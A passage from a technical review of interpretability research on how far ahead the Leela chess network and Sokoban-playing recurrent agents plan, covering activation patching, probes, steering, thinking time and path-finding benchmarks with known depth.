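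The causal curve may not fall steadily, even among the player's own moves. In set 11223, the third move's square lacks the advantage it has in similar sets, and head L12H12 relies mainly on the fifth move. If the third move has a smaller effect than the fifth in this set, a threshold between the two effects would give a depth of 5 under the loose rule and 1 under the strict rule.

### One network, several depths

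Cruz tested the sets 11223 and 11233, which begin with the same pattern of three moves, on the same network by the same method. With any threshold that excludes the faint effect in 11233, the farthest detectable move is the fifth in 11223 and at most the third in 11233. Assigning Leela a single depth therefore requires choosing a set or combining them. The largest depth over all sets shows that lookahead to that depth occurs in at least one set, whereas an average would depend on how often each pattern appears in the collection.

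Position type also matters within a set. In set 112, head L12H12 has a much larger role when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, is more active in longer lines without checkmate. The depth of seven therefore describes the network on certain kinds of puzzle, not the network alone.

Splitting the puzzles also leaves fewer in each group. Cruz analysed only sets with at least 50 puzzles, and a collection of 2,200 can contain at most 44 sets of that size. The cost in precision is considerable. Jenner and colleagues reported an average effect of 1.88 with two standard errors of 0.04, from about 22,500 puzzles. That implies a standard deviation of about 3 between puzzles. In a group of 50 with the same spread, two standard errors would be

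2 × 3 / √50 ≈ 0.85.

The real margin may be smaller, since puzzles within a group should be more alike. Still, a strong effect like the third move's would stand out in a group of 50, while a small one at the seventh move could easily be indistinguishable from noise. The shaded bands in Cruz's patching plots show how much the effects vary between puzzles, not the uncertainty of the average.

Cruz argues that the regularities across sets make selective analysis an unlikely explanation. The consistent order for the third and fifth moves gives this argument some support, although Cruz derived the hypothesis from the same results that support it. For the seventh move, the order is only partly consistent, and only between sets that begin alike.

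### Two competing lines

The depth of Leela's lookahead along one line does not show whether it also represents alternative lines. Jenner told Filan that the original experiments could not establish whether the network starts from a desirable future move and prepares for it, or takes several candidate moves and looks at what follows each.

Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles, filtered from 4 million, in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Within each line, Leela also had to give at least 70% to the second move and at least 70% to the third. The player's moves had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded checkmates and required altered boards that worked for both lines.

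With the lines labeled A and B, patching the square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and patching the square of A's first move did the same for B's. Patching the square of B's *third* move often raised the odds of A's first move too, so Leela's choice depends on information about the later move in each line.

Some of this happens because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose moves A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 on the logarithmic scale and leaves every other score alone, A rises to 63%. The result is therefore what we would expect if Leela evaluated the two lines separately and compared them only in its final output. L12H12 is consistent with this, because in these puzzles it carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little crossing between lines.

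The effects were small, and the four groups that Cruz plots have 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, so two fall below the cut-off of 50 used elsewhere. The evidence supports a breadth of two at a depth of three. Every line in this test is only three moves long, so it can't show whether the network considers alternatives at the fifth or seventh move.

Jenner told Filan about an informal experiment that bears more directly on whether Leela compares lines of play. He and his colleagues set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a similar mating sequence. Intervening on one of the moves left Leela's evaluation high, but intervening on both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects, as if the evaluation were that of the better line. They never found a way to run this experiment over many puzzles and did not publish it.

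### Parallel computation in a newer Leela network

Lin and colleagues studied breadth in BT4 without choosing future squares in advance. They broke the network's computation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any square at once. Many features correspond to recognisable chess facts, such as an enemy rook covering a square. For each of BT4's two most likely moves, they removed the active features one at a time and kept the 100 whose removal most changed the move's probability.

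They then divided the number of features the two sets shared by the number of distinct features across both. This overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features for two sets of 100, compared with 0.17% for features drawn at random. It averaged 1.63% when BT4 strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when the two were close. The features for one move also affected one another far more than they affected those for the other move. In positions with a strong preference, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average and those for the other move by 1.8%.

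Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. The separation is convincing, but part of it comes from the network's design, which computes each move's score from that move's source and target squares. As expected, two moves that start from the same square shared more features (13.7%). The measure also covers only two moves per position, so it cannot be used to count the alternatives BT4 considers.

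It also doesn't measure depth, because the features behind a move may describe only the current board. In the main case study, BT4 gives most of its probability to three moves, including 35.8% to a pawn capture and 28.8% to immediate checkmate. Lin and colleagues' explanation relies on facts such as a bishop's control of h7 and a pawn's protection of the king, none of which requires representing a later move. Their evidence for lookahead comes from another case, the knight sacrifice on g6, where features for the rook's mating move on h4, at the third ply, influence the choice of the first move.

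## When the network finds the right line and plays something else

The depths of three and seven both come from puzzles that Leela solves, so the line the researchers looked for always begins with the move Leela plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran the lookahead tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (later revised and renamed *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). In many of these puzzles, Leela represents the right line, and this raises the probability of the right first move, but not enough for Leela to play it.

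### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's final step turns activations into move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues also applied this step to the earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. To get the probabilities after layer 8, for instance, they ran the network up to that layer and set everything the later layers would add to zero. They kept the rescaling that Leela applies to its activations in every layer, because the final step takes rescaled activations as input. The resulting probabilities show which move Leela would choose if the later layers added nothing.

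Some versions of the logit lens train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. Such a decoder learns to remove the disagreements between early and late layers that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study, so they did not train any decoders. As a result, their readout can miss information that an early layer stores in a form the final step can't use.

In a tournament between the readouts, the rating rose from 1,117 after layer 11 to 1,670 after layer 13 (the second-to-last layer, since numbering starts at 0) and 2,268 for the full network. On a single puzzle, however, the correct move can become less probable in later layers. In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. The capture's probability falls from 88% after layer 12 to 31% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, where Leela's most probable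 move is a queen retreat.

### 8,648 overridden solutions

Sandmann and colleagues started from the same 900,000 Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues and used similar filters. They kept puzzles in which the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the position arose. They call the remaining 8,648 puzzles "forgotten" and describe their solutions as overridden. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

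Jenner and colleagues left out failures because they worried that Leela may be representing some other line. The condition on later moves partly addresses this worry. Leela would complete the right line if someone else made the first move, so it is at least a sensible line to look for.

A correct top choice at an intermediate layer is weak evidence of lookahead by itself. With so many layers, the right move can rank first in one of them by chance, and the early layers favour aggressive play. In 98.3% of the overridden puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a crude bias toward such moves would often put it first. The capture on f1 already had 46% after the first layer. The correct move still leads at the penultimate layer in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, so in more than half it lost the lead earlier.

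### Repeating the lookahead tests

The network already gives the correct move a low probability in these puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues changed how they chose altered boards for the patching test. They used boards that lowered the move's log odds by at least 1, instead of boards that pushed its probability below 10%. They counted lookahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. By this criterion, they found lookahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use.

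A bilinear probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy on the overridden puzzles, compared with 90% on the solved ones. The researchers had to give the probe the true target square of the first move, since Leela's first choice is wrong. Probes on a randomised network also did worse on the overridden puzzles, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the puzzles rather than from weaker lookahead.

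They then repeated the cut to the single L12H12 entry that links the third move's square to the first move's. In over 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, much as in the original study. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the cut lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log odds.

To test whether the intermediate solution depends on this entry, they repeated the cut and read the move at the penultimate layer. They used the 2,068 puzzles in which patching shows lookahead and the correct move ranks first at that layer.

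| What the researchers cut | Correct move loses the lead | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The entry from the third move to the first in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Only the strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| The entry from the third move to the first in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |

L13H3, one of the heads Cruz identified, partly makes up for the loss of L12H12. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backup components, which take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. The 29.9% is therefore a lower bound on how often the intermediate solution needs the third move. The 44.4% is also a lower bound, since the information may have other routes.

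### A preference for safe play

In 68.3% of the overridden puzzles, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, and measured this with the hand-written evaluation terms of an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. Each term gives a position a number for a concept such as king safety. For every legal move *m*, they computed the change Δ*c*(*m*) that the move makes to the concept, and averaged the changes using the probabilities *π*(*m*) read from a given layer:

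preference for the concept = Σ *π*(*m*) Δ*c*(*m*).

Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the late layers progressively shifted the network's move preferences toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from making threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations. For each concept, they computed the direction that most increases the final output's preference for that concept, then added or subtracted a multiple of that direction on all 64 squares at one layer. Reducing the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,595 overridden puzzles outside that collection.

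This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but steering does more than stop that preference from overriding a solution the network has already found. It also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to involve captures and checks, so any push towards such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts closely tied to those move types did tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45. Steering with the concept of the opponent's threats still worked better than this correlation predicts, by the widest margin of the 31 concepts tested. How the network implements the preference remains unknown.

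Training does not seem to have favored the safe moves. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the overridden puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

Leela's estimate of the outcome suggests that it does not recognise the win in these puzzles, although the word "overridden" may imply that it does and then declines it. Its estimated chance of winning averages 21.6% in these puzzles, compared with 63.0% in the solved ones, and rises to 75.6% only after the solution is played. Information about the right line reaches the move probabilities even though the estimated chance of winning stays low.

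### Shifting a probability and changing a choice

Whether the third move counts towards Leela's causal depth in these puzzles depends on what an intervention has to achieve:

| Criterion | Result of cutting the entry in L12H12 | Does the third move count? |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable shift in the correct move's log odds | A fall of more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Yes |
| A change in the top move, read at the penultimate layer | The correct move loses the lead in 29.9% of the selected puzzles, against 5.8% or 9.8% for the controls | Yes, unless the required share is higher |
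| A change from the correct move to another in the move played | Impossible, since Leela was not playing the correct move | No |

The same network, puzzles and cut can therefore give either a causal depth of three or no evidence of lookahead. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, Leela gives the queen's retreat 37.0% and the capture 5.8%, so the capture trails by ln(37.0/5.8) ≈ 1.9 on the logarithmic scale. Cutting the entry roughly doubles that gap, but Leela doesn't choose the capture before or after the cut. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) points out that, in language models, one can measure how an intervention changes the gap between the right answer and a fixed alternative even when the model answers wrongly.

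*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the usual score based on the top answer applies a threshold to the same quantity that a graded measure reports. In chess, the shift in log odds needed to cross that threshold varies with the lead, so a change in the top move doesn't always require a large shift. At the penultimate layer, the correct move lost the lead in 29.9% of puzzles, but its log odds fell by more than 1 in only 14.7%, so at least half of the changes in the top move came from shifts of 1 or less. The correct move was often only just ahead, with a median probability of 39%.

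On solved puzzles, the correct move usually has a much larger lead. Its median probability in the final output is 79.5%, so a strong effect on log odds can easily leave the network's choice unchanged.

A causal depth based on log odds measures how far ahead a future move can influence Leela's current choice, but not how often that influence is decisive. This distinction is easy to overlook when testing only solved puzzles. In those puzzles, Leela represents the right line, the representation favours the right first move, and Leela plays it, so it is natural to conclude that the lookahead decided the choice. In the overridden puzzles, the representation also favours the right first move, but Leela plays a different one.

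Steering changes Leela's choice in most of the overridden puzzles, but it acts on a general preference rather than on the representation of a particular future move, so the 71.7% doesn't give a causal depth. A more direct test would steer Leela back to the solution and then cut the third move's link to the first. If Leela then stopped choosing the solution, the recovered choice would depend on the third move.

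The complete engine, with search, can also play a different move from the network's first choice. Sandmann and colleagues replaced the network's final probabilities with those from the penultimate layer. Without search, the share of overridden puzzles solved rose from zero to 43.7%. When the engine could examine up to 800 positions, it solved 98.6% with the replacement and 97.8% without it. So the replacement changed the network's choice in nearly half of the puzzles but made little difference to the engine's play.

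Researchers who patch language models also have to choose how to measure a patch's effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that measuring the effect in probability instead of a difference in scores changed how important particular words appeared. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both a graded effect and the share of predictions that flip, and prefers the graded effect as a measure of how well a patch worked. The graded effect seems right for deciding whether a network uses a representation. But to claim that Leela plays a move *because* of the third move, one must also show that the patch changes which move Leela chooses.

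### Deeper layers and longer lines

The overridden solutions appear and disappear at particular layers, but a later layer does not mean a longer line of play. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) provides evidence on this distinction using another network, Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman could therefore raise its level of play from 700 to 2500 without changing its weights.

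At each rating, Litman disabled the 128 attention heads one at a time and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. If *E*(*l*) is the total size of the changes caused by heads in layer *l*, the average depth of the computation is

Σ *l* × *E*(*l*) / Σ *E*(*l*).

What Litman calls the causal centre of mass moved deeper as the rating rose. For forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, it moved by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece. That is a substantial shift, since Maia-3 has eight layers. The centre also moved deeper for quiet moves and for blunders, even though blunders became less probable at higher ratings.

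If depth in layers increased with the number of moves considered, longer mates should show a larger shift. Litman compared the shift for each puzzle's solution with the shift for the best other move in the same position. The solution's shift was larger by 0.154 layers for mates in one, 0.098 for mates in two and 0.115 for mates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. The largest difference, 0.513 layers, was for knight forks, which a player can recognise from the squares a knight attacks. Two of the later heads that become more important for these forks appear to follow that pattern of squares.

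The comparison covers only how far the computation moves as the rating rises, so longer mates could still use deeper layers at any one rating. Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, and that the shift in Maia-3 goes in the same direction. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the experiment did not test whether Maia-3 represents any later move. Measuring its lookahead depth would require probing or patching future moves, and the result would have to be reported with the skill rating, since the same weights rely on different heads at 700 and 2500.

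## Sokoban agents and plans read 50 steps ahead

Leela works out each position from scratch, but the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues carries a plan from one move to the next and keeps working on it. A probe still predicts at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead, much further than the seven moves reported for chess. But the Sokoban probe has an easier prediction task than the chess probes, and the length of the network's plans depends on how long it has been running.

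### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid of walls and floor. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. A step is one move by the player to a neighbouring square, whether or not the move pushes a box.

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has 1.29 million parameters and three layers, each with a grid of activations that matches the board square by square. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the activations on that square and its immediate neighbours. The network runs three times per game step, and each run, called a tick, updates all three layers, so the network makes nine layer updates before each move.

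Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning for 2 billion steps of play. It received rewards for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and a small penalty for every step. They gave it no planning algorithm and no model of the rules. It solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set.

### A prediction without a time

For each square, the probe predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it (up, down, left or right), or that no box will leave it again. The probe is linear, and it uses only the activations on the square in question. Its F1 score is 86.4%. This score combines precision *P*, the share of the probe's predictions that are right, with recall *R*, the share of actual cases that it finds:

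F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right.

The label doesn't specify when a move will happen. A right arrow on a square means that the next box to leave it will go right, whether on the next step or much later. The researchers work out the distance afterwards, from when the move takes place. Suppose the probe gives a right arrow for a square at step 10, and a box leaves that square to the right at step 60. This counts as a correct prediction 50 steps ahead. If the arrow stays in place, it also counts as correct at 49 steps, 48 steps and so on down to 1, which helps explain why the score stays so high.

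The chess probes had a harder task. Each chess probe had to predict the landing square of one particular move in the line, so finding the right squares in the wrong order would have counted as failure. The Sokoban probe only had to predict the direction in which a box would leave a square, so it could succeed without identifying the order of the moves.

The 90% is therefore good evidence that the network represents routes for its boxes, including boxes that the agent won't touch for a long time. It is not evidence that the network represents a sequence of 50 actions. A level might need about ten pushes for each of four boxes, with walks in between. A network that represented only the four short routes, without their order or the walks between them, could still score well at a distance of 50.

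The label also omits some of what the network represents. If two boxes will leave the same square in different directions, the label records only the first departure. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same network without a probe and found that it represents the two pushes separately. Some of its activations predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The second push appears in the long-term activations well in advance, then moves to the short-term ones once the first push is over. The network therefore distinguishes sooner from later at least coarsely, and a probe trained on labels that included timing might have measured how finely.

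### Which moves count at a distance of 50

Taufeeque and colleagues collected the probe's data on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each attempt, because the plan is still forming then. A box movement can therefore count at a distance of 50 steps only if it comes at about step 55 or later. The median solution to the ordinary training levels takes 30 steps, so most of those levels could contribute no movements at this distance.

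As a result, the two ends of the curve describe different sets of levels. Nearly every attempt contributes to the accuracy at a distance of 5, but only long attempts contribute at 50. Long levels are probably harder to plan, and predictions 50 steps ahead have to be made early in the attempt, when the plan is less complete. Both would lower the accuracy at 50. But an unsolved level runs until the 120-step limit, and a stuck agent may be easy to predict, which would raise it. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. Recomputing the whole curve using only attempts of at least 55 steps would show how much this selection matters.

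The 90% is also a share of the movements that took place, so if the probe puts an arrow on a square that no box ever leaves, the error lowers the F1 score but not the 90%.

One comparison network is a smaller DRC with a single layer that runs once per step. Its probe has an F1 of 72.3% and predicts near movements well but distant ones less well. The other is a ResNet, which has no memory and has to work out its plan again from the board at every step. A probe on all its layers together has an F1 of 84.5% and predicts movements 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. With an accuracy threshold of 80%, the ResNet and the full DRC would both have a decodable depth of at least 50, although the ResNet solves 59.4% of medium levels and the DRC solves 76.6%. With a threshold of 90%, only the DRC would have a decodable depth of at least 50.

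Two networks can have similar decodable depths but play at quite different levels, because the probe predicts what a network will do, good or bad. The probe would score well even on a network that formed bad plans and stuck to them. The ResNet result also depends on combining the network's layers, since no single layer gave an F1 above 63.9%.

### Changing the next push

To test whether the network uses these arrows, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations so that the probe would predict a different direction, and checked whether the agent followed it. Let *h* be the activation on a square and *p* the probe's weights for the desired direction, so that the probe's score for that direction is *h* · *p*, leaving out a constant. The edit is the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level *α*:

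*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) × max(0, *α* − *h* · *p*).

When the score is already above *α*, the activation stays as it is. The researchers first tried adding a fixed multiple of *p*, but this made the agent move at random. They then tried a range of values for *α* and reported the best.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edit succeeds, average | Edit succeeds, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box leaves a square | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
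| Direction in which the agent leaves a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to receive a box | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average counts each alternative direction separately. The best case counts a success if any of the three alternatives works. The researchers added the best case because the agent tends to resist edits that would obviously ruin the level, such as pushing a box against a wall from which it can no longer reach a target. An average of 43.7% means that about 1.3 of the three alternatives work. (In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues give 82.5% for the box probe when any alternative counts.)

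The ranking by F1 doesn't match the ranking by causal effect. The probe for the next box has a slightly higher F1 than the probe for the agent's directions, but editing with it works less often. Editing with either works far less often than editing with the probe for box directions, although all three are fairly easy to decode. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent's directions have a weaker effect because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The test included moves with and without a push.

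The causal test covers only the nearest step of the plan, because the edit changes the direction of the agent's next move and the researchers check that same move. The 90% at 50 steps comes from decoding alone.

Two small experiments in the earlier paper involve arrows further ahead. In an almost empty level, the researchers imposed a winding route for a box during the first four steps. The agent followed it until the edits stopped, then the network replaced the rest with a route that had fewer turns. In another level, the agent could walk to a box by either of two equally good paths. Without any edit, it went three steps to the right, turned round and took the left path. When the researchers edited the arrows along one path, on the first step only, the agent committed to that path. Distant arrows can therefore influence the agent when the alternatives are equal, but the network will revise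 them if it finds a better route. Each result comes from a single hand-made level.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested arrows further ahead more systematically in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a similar DRC agent for 250 million steps and probed it for the direction in which a box will next leave a given square and the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square. Each probe multiplies the 32 activations on one square by weights for five possible answers, so it has only 160 parameters.

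The baseline was the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. Averaged over the five answers, the F1 for box directions was 93.5% from the second layer's activations and 25.4% from the board. This baseline is weak because the contents of a single square give almost no information about where a box will go. When both probes also used the eight surrounding squares, the F1 rose to 94.7% from the activations and 52.3% from the board. The remaining gap of 42 points is large enough to conclude that the network computed much of the information the probe reads from its activations. But a linear probe can't work out a route around walls, so a more flexible probe on the whole board would be a more demanding baseline.

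Bush and colleagues then designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 25 in which it can push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each type. Left alone, the agent takes the short way. The intervention has two parts:

1. At every step, the researchers add the probe's direction for "never" to the squares along the short way.
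2. They add the direction for the long way to its first square, until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it.

An attempt counts as a success only if the agent solves the level by the long route. The researchers repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size for comparison.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random directions | Box goes the long way | Same, random directions |
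|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the walking levels, the random control directions sent the agent the long way 27.8% of the time, with wide variation between the five random probes. In the third layer, they sent a box the long way only 4.1% of the time. The 80.6% success rate for boxes is therefore at least as convincing as the 98.8% for the agent, because it exceeds its control by 76.5 points rather than 71.0.

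The success with the agent's path seems to conflict with the 7.1% that Taufeeque and colleagues found for the agent's directions. The networks and labels differ, but the choice of levels probably matters most. The walking levels offer two paths to the boxes, which is where the agent's directions should matter. A representation's causal score can range from very low to nearly perfect depending on which levels researchers test.

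These interventions edit squares that the agent has not yet reached and change what it does now, so they show that parts of the plan ahead of the agent matter, but not how far ahead. The edits cover the whole short way at once, including squares right next to the agent. When Bush and colleagues left those squares alone and only added arrows to the first few squares of the long way, success fell, especially in the walking levels. To measure a causal depth, they would have had to edit one square at a time and record how the effect on the next move declines with the square's distance from the agent.

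Their closest approach to such a test uses 200 levels with a corridor. One box stands next to a target at the entrance, and a second box and target are at the far end. By default, the agent pushes the first box straight onto the near target, which blocks the corridor, so it fails all 200 levels. The researchers then added an arrow for the agent's later step onto the target at the entrance, on its way into the corridor. In the second layer, this edit was highly successful at making the agent push the first box out of the way instead. Editing a later step of the plan thus changed an earlier one in the intended way, the kind of result Jenner and colleagues lacked for Leela. However, the later step is only a short distance away.

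### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains where the arrows come from. Each layer has 32 activations per square, and the values of one such activation across the whole board form a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A typical one is high on every square from which a box will move right. They call these path channels, and the plan can be read off them directly. The network builds it in several stages:

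1. **Starting.** The first weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and place short pieces of route next to them.
2. **Extending.** Other weights copy an arrow from one square to the next. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that continue straight on are stronger than those that turn, so a route mostly turns where it can't continue.
3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets contribute negative values, which keep a route from running through them.
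4. **Pruning.** When a route hits a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it through the same weights and weakens it, until another route can grow in its place.
5. **Choosing.** Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.
6. **Acting.** The agent's channels copy the box's route, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand. Further channels pick out the arrow on the agent's current square, which gives the next move.

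Interventions tested several of these stages. Removing the weights through which directions suppress each other left two equally good routes active together. To test pruning, the negative values were made positive, and the neighbouring piece of route then survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values have other uses in those channels, such as the competition between directions.

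They also erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. The network clearly relies on carrying its plan from step to step, but this test doesn't show how far ahead the plan reaches, because it erases near and distant parts together. An automated version of the analysis found the same main structures in four more networks, each trained from a different random start.

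Bush and colleagues had already seen routes growing from both ends, several at a time, by watching the probe's predictions change from tick to tick. The mechanism partly supports their description of this process as a search that evaluates plans. The network discards routes that fail, but it compares pieces of route at individual squares, and there is no sign of a list of complete plans with a value for each. The network doesn't seem to compare the lengths of routes either. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter. It usually prefers short routes, apparently because they are finished first.

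### How long a route can get

This mechanism limits the length of a route in two ways. First, a layer update can extend an arrow by only one square, so the nine updates in a step can extend a route by at most about nine squares from each end. Actual growth is slower. On a 20 × 20 level, routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps.

The second limit is that a route's activations fade as the route gets longer. On a 40 × 40 level, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. Waiting longer can't fix this if the end of the route has faded. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 kept routes strong over longer distances and let the agent solve larger levels. A larger factor sometimes helped more, but it could also make the activations chaotic.

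A limit of 10 to 15 squares is compatible with predictions 50 steps ahead. The limit applies to one continuous piece of route, while the 50 steps can include pushing several boxes and walking between them. In an 8 × 8 area, few boxes need to travel further than 15 squares. Since the network extends the routes of several boxes in parallel, the time it needs should depend more on the longest route than on the total number of steps.

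The limit is visible in zig-zag levels, where the agent has to push boxes through winding lanes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network solves these levels up to 15 × 15, with five lanes, and fails from 16 × 16 onwards. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 lets it solve them up to 25 × 25.

The number 15 is the width of the level, not a lookahead depth, and the route through the lanes is much longer. The agent also doesn't need the complete route before it starts. In the larger levels, it pushes boxes through some of the lanes and then fails to find the rest of the way, so in the levels it solves, it may well have completed the plan while moving. The network's final stage only accepts 10 × 10 boards, so for larger ones the researchers replaced it with a simple probe that agrees with the original on 77.9% of moves. Some failures could come from this replacement, but the improvement after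 strengthening the weights suggests that fading routes are the main cause.

### Thinking time

Researchers can give the network more time by making the agent stand still at the start of a level while the ticks continue. With six of these thinking steps, the DRC of Taufeeque and colleagues solves an extra 4.7% of levels. Its plans also grow, with longer chains of arrows starting at the boxes and arrows on more squares. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in 1,000 levels, and the F1 of their probes rose over those ticks.

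A plan can be more accurate without being longer, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether extra time lets the agent take more distant consequences into account. They used corridor levels like those described above, with 80 levels for each corridor length: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To avoid blocking the entrance, the agent has to register that it needs to reach the far end of the corridor.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
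|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Each extra step, with its nine layer updates, adds about four squares. The decoded plans for a 14-square corridor show why. The agent at first plans to push the near box onto its target. Meanwhile, a path grows backwards from the far end, and the plan for the near box changes when this path reaches the entrance. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a measured depth can increase while the weights stay the same. The levels are rotated and reflected copies of a few designs, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere.

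The agent also gains thinking time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting in the first five steps. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. The F1 of the box probe rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 at comparable moments without one. The ResNet, which has no memory and gains nothing from waiting, learned to almost never walk in circles, which suggests that the cycles aren't just a flaw that more training would remove.

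The depth of this kind of network therefore depends on its computing time as well as its weights, so a reported depth should state the time. At the first tick of a level, the plan is only a few short pieces next to the boxes and targets. By the time the 50-step measurements begin, the network has had at least five steps, or 15 ticks. Reporting the depth at several numbers of ticks would be more informative than a single value, because it would show how fast the plan grows and the depth at which it stops growing. That final depth is closer to a property of the weights alone. Leela's depth can be reported without a computing time, since without search the network runs exactly once per position.

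More thinking steps don't always help. The network gained slightly less from 16 steps than from 6. On larger boards, it solved one level only after 128 steps, but it solved another with 0 to 16 steps and failed it with 32 or more.

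## Path-finding puzzles where the required depth is known

Nobody knows how far ahead Leela or the Sokoban network looks, so a measured depth of 7 or 50 can't be checked against a true value. In a path-finding puzzle, the experimenter decides how many steps the solver has to work through. If a network reliably solves such puzzles without a shortcut, a good depth measure should return that number. Researchers have also worked out how some small path-finding networks operate, so the measure can be checked against those mechanisms too.

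### A small tree by hand

Take a tree with these six edges, listed in random order:

2→5, 9→1, 4→7, 1→6, 7→2, 4→9.

The start is 4 and the goal is 6. Node 4 has edges to 7 and 9, and nothing near the start favours either. Working back from the goal, the only edge into 6 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 9, which is a child of 4, so the first move is 9. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a solver has to find the path from goal to root first and then reverse it, because a node can have several children but only one parent.

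Even here, the number of steps depends on how one counts. The path has three edges, but two lookups (6 to 1, then 1 to 9) are enough to find the first move. Xu and colleagues would call this a depth of three. They leave out depth two because the answer is then the node next to the goal.

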